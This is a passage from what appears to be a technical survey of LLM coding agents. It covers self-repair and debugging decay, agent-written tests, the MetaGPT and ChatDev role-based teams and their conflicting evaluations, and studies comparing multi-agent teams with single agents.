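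They also tested whether the quality of the error explanations was limiting repair. They took 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong and collected two explanations of each from human programmers and two from GPT-4. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. The repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's explanations and 52.6% of the time with the human ones. On competition problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%.

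GPT-4's explanations of the errors were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 for the human explanations. The human explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, but GPT-4's never did. Weaker models also repaired more programs when a stronger model explained the errors. A failed test gives the right answer for one input, so these models mainly lacked a correct explanation of the cause.

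### When a repair is worth it

A simple calculation shows when repair should win. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p, a repair of a failed program succeeds with probability r, and both cost the same. With a budget of four, the agent can make four fresh attempts, or two fresh attempts with one repair each. Four fresh attempts all fail with probability (1−p)⁴, so the chance of at least one success is

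1 − (1−p)⁴

An attempt and its repair both fail with probability (1−p)(1−r). Two such pairs therefore succeed with probability

1 − [(1−p)(1−r)]²

Two attempts with one repair each succeed more often than four fresh attempts when r, the chance that a repair fixes a failed attempt, is greater than p, the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds, because (1−p)(1−r) is then smaller than (1−p)². With p = 0.3, four fresh attempts succeed 76% of the time. Two attempts with repairs succeed 82% of the time if r is 0.4, and 69% if r is 0.2.

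Whether to repair the code or start over therefore depends on the quality of the explanation. If a new attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.4, starting over would be better than repair at GPT-4's 33% success rate, but repair would be better at the 53% rate it reached with human explanations.

The rule assumes that the tests reliably recognize a correct program. If they don't, the agent may stop at a wrong program or discard a correct one, so it needs another way to choose among its candidates. The rule also assumes that attempts are independent, which is rarely true. Ten repairs of the same bad program tend to keep its flawed approach, which may be why GPT-4 did poorly with two initial programs and ten repairs each.

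Differences between tasks can favor repair, however. Suppose p is 0.6 on half the tasks and zero on the other half. The average is still 0.3, but a task that has failed once is more likely to be an impossible one, so a second fresh attempt has only about a 0.17 chance of success. A repair with a 0.2 chance of success would be the better next step, even though 0.2 is below the average p. We should therefore compare r with the success rate of fresh attempts on tasks that have already failed once.

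The break-even point also depends on how much compute a repair takes. If it takes c times as much as a fresh attempt, the break-even point is r = 1 − (1−p)^c. At p = 0.3, a repair that takes twice as much compute has to succeed 51% of the time, and one that takes half as much only 16%. For a short function, a repair can easily take more compute than a fresh attempt, since the model has to read the old program and the errors and write an explanation. In a large repository, starting over may take more, because the agent has to find the relevant files again.

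### Later rounds and restarts

Most of the benefit of repair comes early. Chen, Lin and colleagues allowed ten rounds, but successful runs of Self-Debugging mostly ended within three. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured the decline for 18 models on HumanEval, with one initial program and up to five repairs. They fitted the curve

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

where E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t, E₀ is the share of problems solved by the first program, and λ is the rate of decline. Effectiveness halves every ln(2)/λ attempts. That comes to about half an attempt for GPT-3.5 Turbo (λ = 1.33) and one and a half for Qwen2.5-Coder (λ = 0.46).

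Adnan and Kuhn's curve doesn't quite support their claim that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. It starts from the first program, so the initial drop compares writing code with repairing it. Easy bugs also get fixed first, so later rounds would look less effective even if the model debugged as well as before.

The test of restarting is more useful. It kept the limit of six attempts but cleared the history partway through, leaving only the problem statement. Each model restarted at the point where, according to its curve, effectiveness should have dropped by half or by 80%. With the earlier restart, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rose from 84.1% to 92.1% and Llama 3.1 8B from 72.6% to 82.3%. Codestral fell slightly with the earlier restart, from 89.0% to 88.4%, but rose to 91.5% with the later one. All nine models improved with at least one of the two timings,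 though choosing the better one afterward makes restarts look somewhat better than they are.

The break-even rule gives a rough guide to when to restart. If the first repair has a 40% chance of success and the chance halves each round, the third repair has a 10% chance, which is lower than the 17% chance for a fresh attempt in the example with impossible tasks. Restarting a round earlier may even be worthwhile, because a new program also gets a new first repair.

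These decay rates come mostly from small or older models, so they don't carry over to the best models of 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 93.9% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt and the rest within about two attempts, so there was no decline to measure. Some newer systems still limit the number of rounds. *AgentForge* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026), for example, allows three repairs by default.

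*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six stronger models from late 2025 on repairs to real projects, using mini-SWE-agent and the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In runs where the agent wrote test files, it ran them an average of 6.5 times when it failed the task and 4.8 times when it solved it. As with SWE-agent's longer failed runs, harder tasks may explain the difference.

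### Tests the agent writes for itself

Chen, Tao and colleagues measured how reliable a model's own tests are by asking four models to write ten tests per problem from the description. GPT-4o predicted the right output in about 90% of its HumanEval tests, but only 59% of its test suites were entirely correct. For the weakest model, the figure was 44%.

That is too many errors for easy problems. GPT-4o's first program was right on 92% of the HumanEval problems. If faulty test suites were spread evenly across the problems, about 38 of every 100 would have a correct program and a suite containing an error, while at most 8 would have a wrong program. Most test failures would then be false alarms. Two rounds of repair using full results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own tests lowered its score from 94.5% to 87.2%. Using the benchmark's tests instead, the same procedure raised the score from 94.5% to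 97.6%.

On harder problems, a failed test more often means a real bug. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems, GPT-4o rose from 46.0% to 49.1% when it was told only that its program had failed tests it had written itself. When it also saw the details of the failure, it reached only 48.0%, since a wrong expected output can mislead the model further. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained nothing from being told only that its program had failed, and it lost 6.5 points when it also saw the details.

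Showing the model what its program did, without saying whether the result was right, was safer. Chen, Tao and colleagues ran the programs on test inputs the models had written and recorded the values of variables after each block of code. On LiveCodeBench, all four models scored 0.5 to 1.6 points above their starting scores after two rounds. Results on the easier benchmarks were mixed but mostly better than with full test results. This record can't contain a wrong expected answer, but the model still has to judge whether the values make sense.

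Agents that repair repositories have the project's existing tests to rely on as well. In the study by Chen, Peng and colleagues, writing new tests had little connection with success. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files in 83.6% of its runs and solved 74.4% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4% and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Since the models differ in many other ways, the researchers also changed the prompt for four of them and compared each with its own earlier runs:

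| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved, before and after | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks solved is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because 27 newly solved tasks offset 27 newly failed ones. For these models, asking for more tests didn't raise the resolve rate, and leaving them out saved a lot of tokens. Small losses remain possible, since the 95% interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The agents could still run the project's own tests and check code directly from the command line, so the experiment doesn't measure what they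 would lose without any feedback from running code.

The contents of the test files may help explain why they mattered so little. For all five models that wrote enough tests to analyze, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and 5 assertions per solved task. The agents seem to have used many of these files to see what the program was doing, which a short command can often show just as well.

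Results from late 2025 may not hold for newer models, and SWE-bench Verified leaves little room to measure improvement because the top resolve rate was already 97% in September 2026, according to *SLR-Eval* (2026). One newer result suggests that more disciplined checking helps. *XFlow* (2026) describes a system that makes agents follow set working rules, and its examples of good practice include running the relevant tests or reproducing the bug. With this system, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in mini-SWE-agent rose from 77.4% to 79.8% on Verified, a gain of 12 tasks out of 500. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of testing from that of the other rules.

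## Teams of agents with job roles: MetaGPT and ChatDev

MetaGPT and ChatDev split the work of writing a program among several agents, each with a job title. Both copy the waterfall model, an old way of organizing software projects in which design, coding and testing happen in a fixed order, each using the results of the stage before. They differ mainly in how the agents communicate. MetaGPT's agents write documents for one another, while ChatDev's agents talk in pairs.

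The argument for dividing the work is that a one-sentence request leaves too much open. Hong and colleagues say that a model asked for a whole program at once tends to leave functions unfinished or forget dependencies, and that smaller jobs, such as analyzing the requirements or choosing packages, give it more guidance. But when the work is divided, the request can change as it passes from one agent to the next. Hong and colleagues compare free conversation between models to the game of telephone, in which a message gets distorted as people pass it on, so they require documents in fixed formats.

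### One request through MetaGPT

Hong and colleagues' worked example starts with a one-line request for a Python app with a window in which the user can draw an image. Five agents handle it in order:

1. The **product manager** writes a requirements document. It contains goals, user stories (short statements of what a user wants to do), a comparison with competing products and a list of requirements.
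2. The **architect** turns this into a design, with a list of files, the classes and functions in each, and a diagram of which part calls which.
3. The **project manager** splits the design into tasks, one per code file.
4. The **engineer** writes the files.
5. The **QA engineer** (for quality assurance) writes unit tests, which check small parts of the program separately, and looks for bugs.

But the documents printed in the paper don't match the request. The product manager's document describes a color meter, a tool that shows the color values of the pixel under the mouse. The architect's design is also for a color meter, with four files in a package called `color_meter`, and its "Anything UNCLEAR" section reads "The requirement is clear to me." The engineer's file, `color_picker.py`, defines a button that opens a color dialog, which could belong to either program. The last picture shows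 a finished drawing app. The documents may come from another run, but they still show that little in this sequence would catch a mistake at the first step, because each agent checks its work mainly against documents from the agents before it.

The QA engineer's tests are weak, too. One checks that the picker starts out black, and another sets a new color and checks that the picker returns it. Neither clicks the button. The line that should import the picker from `color_picker.py` is commented out, so the test file would stop with an error if run by itself. A note above that line says the class might be moved to a file of that name, but it was already there.

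### The message pool and the retries

MetaGPT's agents publish their documents in a shared message pool that every agent can read, instead of sending them to each other directly. Each role subscribes only to certain kinds of message, to limit the irrelevant text in its input. The architect, for example, reads the product manager's requirements but has little use for the QA engineer's reports. An agent starts work once all the documents it depends on have arrived, so the subscriptions also determine the order of work.

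In the first version of MetaGPT, agents reviewed code only by reading it, and they missed errors. Hong and colleagues then added a repair loop in which the engineer agent writes and runs unit tests for its code. If a test fails, the engineer looks through its stored messages, compares the code with the requirements and the design, and revises it. The loop ends when the tests pass or after three retries.

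### What MetaGPT's parts added

With GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval and 87.7% of MBPP. Repeatedly running and fixing the code accounted for 4.2 and 5.4 points of those scores, respectively.

Hong and colleagues compare the HumanEval result with the 67% that OpenAI had published for GPT-4, which makes the gain look like 19 points. In a fairer comparison in their appendix, plain GPT-4 averaged 72.4% over five runs when its raw replies were scored, and 81.2% when a short script first extracted the code from each reply. Without the repair loop, MetaGPT's score would be 85.9 − 4.2, or 81.7%. So on these short functions, which leave a product manager or an architect little to decide, the roles and documents added almost nothing, and almost all of MetaGPT's advantage over plain GPT-4 came from running the code.

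Hong and colleagues also wrote SoftwareDev, a set of 70 tasks for larger programs, which should give the roles more to do. The tasks include small games, data processing and image programs. Some prompts are a single sentence, such as "Create a snake game." Others fill a paragraph, such as one that lists every field of a customer database. People rated each program's "executability" as 1 (doesn't work), 2 (runs, but imperfectly), 3 (nearly perfect) or 4 (flawless). They also counted the corrections a person had to make, each of up to three lines. The repair loop raised the average rating only from 3.67 to 3.75, but it cut the corrections from 2.25 to 0.83 per program.

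To test the roles themselves, Hong and colleagues removed some of them:

| Agents | Executability | Corrections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer only | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
| + product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| + product manager and architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| + product manager and project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

The full team did much better for about 50% more money, but these averages come from only two tasks. The engineer working alone is also a poor stand-in for a single-agent system. It normally fills in files that an architect has specified, and here it got no specification. GPT-4 with a prompt meant for writing a whole small game would probably have scored above 1.0, the lowest possible rating. So the table shows that MetaGPT's engineer depends on the other roles' documents, but not that writing a program requires four agents.

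### ChatDev's chain of conversations

ChatDev divides the work into the same kinds of stages but replaces the documents with dialogue. Qian and colleagues call the sequence a chat chain. It has three phases, with five subtasks in all:

- **Design**, in which the agents settle what the program should do and how to build it.
- **Coding**, which consists of writing the code and then completing any parts left unfinished.
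- **Testing**, which consists of a code review, in which an agent reads the program, and a system test, which runs it.

ChatDev assigns each subtask to two agents, an instructor who says what to do and an assistant who does it. In the system test, for example, a tester instructs a programmer. Other roles include a chief executive, a chief technology officer and a reviewer. The two agents talk until the assistant marks an answer as the agreed solution, or until they reach ten rounds or have two rounds in which the code doesn't change.

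If M_t is the conversation so far, i the instructor's message and a the assistant's reply, one round looks like this:

i_{t+1} = Instructor(M_t)

a_{t+1} = Assistant(M_t, i_{t+1})

M_{t+1} = M_t ⊕ (i_{t+1}, a_{t+1})

This resembles the single-agent loop, except that the replies come from a second model instead of the computer, so most rounds contain no tool feedback. The main exception is the system test, where the conversation includes the Python interpreter's error messages.

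The complete record of every conversation would usually be too long for the input of common models of the time, so ChatDev keeps the full dialogue only within a phase. When the phase ends, the scaffold extracts the solutions, such as a list of features or the current code, and drops the discussion that led to them. The next phase starts from a fixed prompt and the solutions of all earlier phases. A detail that an agent mentioned in the design phase is therefore lost unless a solution includes it.

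The last part of the design, which Qian and colleagues call "communicative dehallucination", deals with vague instructions. A programmer agent told to fix a missing dependency may guess the wrong package. In the completion, review and system-test subtasks, the assistant therefore has to ask the instructor for details, such as the exact names of the package and class it needs, and wait for a reply before it changes the code.

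### What ChatDev's parts added

Qian and colleagues also built their own set of tasks, the Software Requirement Description Dataset, or SRDD. It has 1,200 short descriptions of programs in 40 categories, modeled on the categories of app stores. A language model wrote most of the text, and people guided the cleanup. ChatDev's score on SRDD is the product described earlier, completeness × executability × consistency, which Qian and colleagues call quality. They measured it with the chain cut short at different points, and then with other parts removed:

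| Version | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after writing the code | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.2512 |
| Stop after completing it | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.3690 |
| Stop after the review | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.3717 |
| Full chain, with the system test | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.3953 |
| Full chain, no questions first | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.3094 |
| Full chain, no roles | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.2212 |

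Over 80% of the gain after the first draft came from the completion step. This is partly because placeholders lower the completeness score, and the step exists to fill them in. The review added almost nothing to quality. Running the program raised executability from 0.81 to 0.88, mostly by exposing simple mistakes. Nearly half of the errors found in the system test were missing modules, and most of the others that Qian and colleagues list were undefined names and failed imports. An interpreter reports these errors without any tests.

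Removing the roles lowered quality the most, to 0.2212, which is below the score of the chain with roles when it stopped at the first draft. But this experiment only removed the role descriptions from the prompts and left the pairs of agents in place. One description told the programmer to prefer graphical interfaces, and without it ChatDev wrote programs that ran only on the command line. Another told the reviewer to look carefully for bugs, and without it the reviewer's comments became too general to act on. The result shows that such instructions matter, but the experiment doesn't test whether a single agent given the same instructions in one prompt would do as well.

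### Two papers with opposite rankings

Each team tested the other's system and found it worse:

| | Hong and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 7 from SoftwareDev | SRDD |
| Model | GPT-4 for MetaGPT | GPT-3.5 for all systems |
| Measure | People's ratings, 1 to 4 | Share of programs that compile and run |
| MetaGPT | 3.75 | 0.41 |
| ChatDev | 2.25 | 0.88 |

ChatDev's two scores conflict less than they appear to, because the two papers grade programs differently. Hong and colleagues give a 2 to a program that runs but has obvious faults, while Qian and colleagues count it as a full success. In a separate list of ratings for the same seven tasks, Hong and colleagues gave ChatDev a 2 or better on five, which would be 0.71 on the other paper's scale, not far below 0.88.

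MetaGPT's scores differ more between the two papers. All seven of the MetaGPT programs that Hong and colleagues list ran, but only 41% did on SRDD. The weaker model explains some of the difference. When Hong and colleagues ran MetaGPT on five tasks with GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, its average rating fell from 3.8 to 2.8. With five whole-number ratings, an average of 2.8 is possible only if at least three of the five programs ran, so even with GPT-3.5, MetaGPT did better when its developers ran it. Both systems also wrote much shorter programs when the rival team ran them. MetaGPT averaged 251 lines in its own paper and 153 in the other, and ChatDev averaged 144 and 78. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that either team set up the other's system poorly, but each team presumably knew its own system best.

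Seven tasks is also a very small sample. The individual ratings average 3.9 for MetaGPT and 2.1 for ChatDev, slightly different from the headline scores of 3.75 and 2.25. Seven whole-number ratings cannot average exactly 3.75 or 2.25, so the headline scores must come from a different set of ratings. MetaGPT without its repair loop averaged 3.67 in the headline comparison but 3.36 on all 70 SoftwareDev tasks.

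Qian and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of programs, one from ChatDev and one from MetaGPT. People preferred ChatDev's program in 88% of pairs and MetaGPT's in 8%. In the same kind of comparison, GPT-4 picked ChatDev's program in only 57% of pairs. A program that doesn't start loses almost any comparison with one that does, so these results may mostly reflect the difference in executability.

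Neither paper checks whether a program does what its user needs, and the vague task descriptions would make that hard. *E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dictionary tool that should let users "manage words", which could mean editing entries or bookmarking them. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) consider the tasks in both sets too simple and ChatDev's measures superficial.

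### The retest in E2EDev

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark that does test behavior. They selected 46 popular web applications from GitHub, such as calculators, forms and small games. For each one, a language model drafted requirements from the source code and wrote tests for them, and people corrected both. About 20% of the requirements and half of the tests needed changes. The benchmark has 244 requirements and 703 tests. Each test opens the generated program in a browser, clicks or types as a user would, and checks what happens. A requirement counts as met only if all of its tests pass.

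One task is a piano played with the mouse or keyboard. When the user clicks a key, the program has to play the right sound file and highlight the key for 150 milliseconds. The printed test clicks a key and checks the highlight, but its step for the sound is empty, so a silent piano would pass. The test finds the key by the label `data-testid`, which the requirement also uses, but the task's general description has `data-test-id`. A program that followed that description would fail even if the piano worked. Such flaws affect every system in the comparison, so they matter more for the absolute scores than for the ranking.

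These are the results with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from late 2025:

| System | Requirements met | Tests passed | Cost per project | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 48.7% | 63.1% | $0.015 | 53 s |
| GPT-Engineer | 53.8% | 69.4% | $0.016 | 59 s |
| ChatDev | 44.7% | 58.1% | $0.174 | 335 s |
| MetaGPT | 5.4% | 10.7% | $0.090 | 366 s |

GPT-Engineer uses one model to analyze the request and write the whole project in a single pass. In Qian and colleagues' tests, its software scored lowest for quality among the three systems, and ChatDev's scored highest. On E2EDev, however, GPT-Engineer beat ChatDev by nine points at less than a tenth of the cost. ChatDev also cost almost twelve times as much as the plain prompt and met fewer requirements.

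How ChatDev compared with the plain prompt depended on the model. With GPT-4o, it was again slightly behind, at 42.7% against 46.0%. With a 70-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was well ahead, at 43.2% against 35.8%, and did better than every other system Liu and colleagues tried with that model. With a 7-billion-parameter version, it scored 11.0%, half the plain prompt's score. Of the five other models tried with MetaGPT, four met none of the requirements and one met 1.7%.

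These tasks may not suit ChatDev's repair loop, because its system test runs Python and a web page of HTML and JavaScript probably gives it little to run. Liu and colleagues used both ChatDev and MetaGPT as published, but rewrote the prompts of two other multi-agent systems to ask for web code. They told SWE-agent to write a new project instead of repairing an old one, and it did no better than ChatDev.

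### Where the requirements got lost

Liu and colleagues had people use 360 of the generated programs, read the code and sort the unmet requirements by cause. ChatDev often left requirements out. Its programmer agent received general guidance from the executive agents but no detailed analysis of the requirements.

A calculator task shows how this happens. If the user presses several operators in a row, such as + and then ×, the display should keep only the last one. ChatDev's design described the function for operator buttons as adding the operator to the display. The design left out the special case, and the finished program got it wrong. Another multi-agent system, Self-Collaboration, had written the special case into its plan and passed the test. ChatDev's rule of passing on only solutions works well if the solutions contain everything that matters.

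Much of ChatDev's cost came from conversations that didn't end. The scaffold ends a subtask when it detects an exact phrase, and the models kept getting the phrase slightly wrong. In one early step, the agents only have to name a programming language after a set marker. They often wrote that they had finished instead, and the conversation continued. During code reviews, stray spaces around the phrase kept the loop going, and every model hit the turn limit.

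MetaGPT's failures fall into three groups:

- In 44% of cases the code was inconsistent, with missing files or syntax errors.
- In 25% a required feature was missing.
- In 31% the feature was there but incomplete or different from what the user had asked for.

More than 43% of the inconsistent cases arose because the engineer ignored the architect's list of files. Over half of the syntax errors were mistakes such as broken imports and unmatched brackets. Liu and colleagues suspect that the engineer's prompt is the cause, since it contains over ten times as much text about using tools as about writing code. They trace many of the missing and altered features to the product manager, which was supposed to restate the user's requirements but shortened or rewrote them instead. The structured documents were meant to prevent this kind of distortion, but they only standardized the format of what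 the agents passed on.

Some of MetaGPT's low scores could also come from tests that rejected working programs for using unexpected names. This clearly happened on HumanEval, which Liu and colleagues ran as a check. MetaGPT with GPT-4o solved 45.7% of the problems, compared with 89.0% for GPT-4o alone. Nearly 30% of MetaGPT's answers had the wrong function name, usually because the planning agents had changed it. Wrong names therefore explain at most 30 of the 43 points that MetaGPT lost, and fewer if some of those functions had other errors. Hong and colleagues had adjusted their prompts to the benchmark's format, which helps explain why MetaGPT scored 85.9% in their test.

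Mismatches with the grader explain much less on the web projects. The people who sorted the failures used the programs themselves, so a working button with the wrong label would not have looked broken to them. In 56% of the failures, the feature was missing or didn't do what the user had asked. The ignored file lists account for about a fifth of the failures (43% of 44%). These are also name mismatches, but between two of MetaGPT's own agents. If a page loads a script under one name and the engineer saved it under another, the page doesn't work for a user either. The proportions vary between models. With GPT-4o-mini, 36 of 54 failures were inconsistent code, and with the smallest Qwen model, 33 of 54 were missing features.

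So the 5.4% mostly reflects a real failure, though one of the published package on an unfamiliar kind of task. A version with prompts written for web pages might do much better, but nobody has shown how much.

### The same roles with better tools

These comparisons mix the effect of dividing work into roles with the quality of the surrounding software. Zeng and colleagues tried MetaGPT and ChatDev and found their tools too rigid for complex work. For example, the agents couldn't freely run shell commands to set up what a program needed. To test the roles separately, Zeng and colleagues rebuilt them on top of SWE-agent, so that every version had the same tools. The agents had to recreate 50 recent Python packages from written requirements. A language model used test results and the code to judge which requirements each program met. It agreed with human experts about as often as the experts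 agreed with each other.

| Roles | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 43.0% | 48.5% |
| Developer, then tester | 53.5% | 45.5% |
| Designer, developer, then tester | 32.8% | 22.6% |

A separate tester helped the stronger model and slightly hurt the weaker one. Zeng and colleagues think the single agent switched between coding and testing so early and so often that it got stuck on local fixes and lost track of the remaining requirements. With a separate tester, the developer wrote all the features first.

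Adding a designer made both models much worse. The developer could still read the original requirements, but it seems to have followed the design instead and repeated its mistakes. In MetaGPT's role experiment, by contrast, an architect and two managers made the programs better. That experiment had only two tasks, and its engineer depended on a design. Here the developer could work directly from detailed requirements, so restating them in a design mainly added a chance for errors.

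### What became of the two projects

Simulating a software company is no longer the main purpose of either project. Hong and colleagues launched MGX, a commercial product based on MetaGPT, in February 2025. Its successor, Atoms, offers to build whole online businesses from a description. ChatDev moved to version 2.0 on January 7, 2026. *ChatDev 2.0 Release*, by OpenBMB, the open-source group that maintains ChatDev, describes the new version as a general platform on which people set up their own teams of agents without writing code. The original version, with its simulated executives, programmers and testers, is still available on a separate branch of the repository.

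## Whether several agents do better than one

MetaGPT and ChatDev give each agent a job title and a place in a sequence. Agents can instead work on different parts of a task at the same time, attempt the same task separately, or check one another's work.

Several agents working in parallel can save time. A second agent can also notice mistakes that the first one missed, because its history doesn't contain the reasoning that led to them. Splitting a long job among agents also keeps each history short, which can save money. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each step adds 1,000 tokens to its history, and the model rereads the whole history every time. The model reads about 5 million tokens. If four agents each take 25 of the steps, the total is only 1.3 million.

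That saving assumes the parts have little to do with each other. Otherwise the agents read the same files and spend tokens on messages, and a message leaves out most of what its sender knows. Mistakes can also add up along a sequence. Kumar and colleagues give a simple condition for when dividing a job pays off. If a single agent fails with probability p, and agent i in a sequence of n agents fails with probability p_i, the sequence does better when

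(1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p_n) > 1−p

If five agents work in sequence and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 59% of the time, unless later agents correct earlier ones. So each smaller job has to be much easier than the whole for the split to help.

### Cognition and Anthropic

In 2025, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Yan's first principle, as summarized in *Cognition / Devin*, was that agents should share their full histories and not just individual messages, because an agent that gets only a short description of its subtask doesn't know what the others have already decided. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025) gives Yan's example of a clone of the game Flappy Bird. If one agent writes the scenery and another writes the bird, each has to guess the size, style and physics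 that the other has chosen.

By contrast, Anthropic's account of its research system, from the same year, seemed to support using several agents. A post on Arize's community forum quotes its main figures. A team of Claude Sonnet 4 helpers led by Claude Opus 4 beat Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. Agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as a chat.

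These positions conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's system did research, where a lead agent can combine overlapping or even contradictory findings in a report, whereas pieces of code that contradict each other don't work. The 90.2% also didn't come from a comparison with equal token budgets. If the usual token figures held in that test, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent, which might have done better with the same number.

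Cognition has since changed its position, announcing in April 2026 that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents in a few specific ways (Cognition, 2026). According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), the new rule is that extra agents may research or review, as long as only one writes. Anthropic's Claude Code now offers helper agents and agent teams, and OpenAI's Codex can run several agents at once in separate copies of a project, according to *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026).

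### Five architectures on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of teams and single agents, with 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** three agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator (a lead agent) gives work to three others, then checks and combines the results.
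- **Decentralized:** three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator leads, but the other agents can also message each other.

The table shows the average single-agent score on each benchmark and the relative change for the best and worst kind of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
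| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The run records help explain the extremes. In Finance Agent, one agent could read a company's filings while another read the news and a third studied the effect on the company's operations. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and did none of it in depth. In PlanCraft, making an item often took three actions: look up the recipe, move the materials and craft. The centralized team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, so two of the three did unnecessary work.

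Kim and colleagues gave every architecture the same tools and prompts. The budgets appear to have been unequal, although the researchers describe them as matched. A single agent could take at most ten steps per task, while the three workers in a centralized team could take up to 45 between them. The teams that communicated also used 3.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as the single agent. The larger budget makes the teams' losses on PlanCraft look even worse, and it may explain some of their gains on Finance Agent.

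Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the run records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how much more often the agents failed. The number of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, single agents failed 47.8% of the tasks and independent teams failed 55.6%.

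### Bug repair and terminal tasks

The small average loss on SWE-bench Verified hides two larger effects that point in opposite directions. Three of the nine models that Kim and colleagues list for this benchmark solved 40% of the tasks or fewer on their own: Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini. The other six solved at least 50%. Averaging the two groups separately gives this:

| Architecture | SWE-bench Verified, six stronger models | SWE-bench Verified, three weaker models | Terminal-Bench, all nine models |
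|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 68.3% | 20.0% | 34.4% |
| Centralized | 57.5% | 36.7% | 27.8% |
| Decentralized | 59.2% | 30.0% | 32.2% |
| Hybrid | 58.3% | 36.7% | 29.4% |
| Independent | 48.3% | 36.7% | 35.0% |

Every kind of team helped the weaker models and hurt the stronger ones. But each benchmark sample had only 20 tasks, so GPT-5 nano's rise from 5% to 35% in a centralized team means it solved seven tasks instead of one. Grouping the models by their single-agent scores also exaggerates the pattern, because a model that was unlucky alone lands in the weaker group and would probably score higher on a second try with any architecture.

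Terminal-Bench shows a similar split. The three models that scored 45% or more on their own did worse in every kind of team. Each of the other six did better in at least one kind, but with four kinds of team and 20 tasks, luck alone would often produce a small gain.

Today's best models solve over 90% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so a team can add little on this kind of bug. Kim and colleagues' results can't show whether a team of the same models would do better than one working alone on tasks it usually fails.

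### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents starts to hurt once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from a regression, an equation fitted to all 260 results. In that equation, the effect of more agents depends on

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single-agent score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a raw score of about 45%. Above that, it is negative.

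The threshold is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which puts the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it, even if the second coefficient is exactly right. Workbench also doesn't fit the rule, since single agents scored 62.9% there and decentralized teams still did slightly better.

Kim and colleagues call this ceiling their most robust finding because, they say, it remains significant in a stricter test that allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark. But the term that remains significant is the single-agent score by itself (p = 0.004), and its positive sign mainly shows that teams also do better on tasks where single agents do well. The term for the ceiling combines the single-agent score with the number of agents, and its p-value in the stricter test is 0.105. The ceiling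 is plausible and fits the bug-repair results, but six benchmarks aren't enough to establish it.

The whole equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, which means that when it is fitted to some of the results and used to predict the rest, it explains about 37% of the variation in scores. Its typical error is only about a fifth smaller than the error from always guessing the average score. A simpler version that uses just the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measurements of how teams communicate added very little predictive power.

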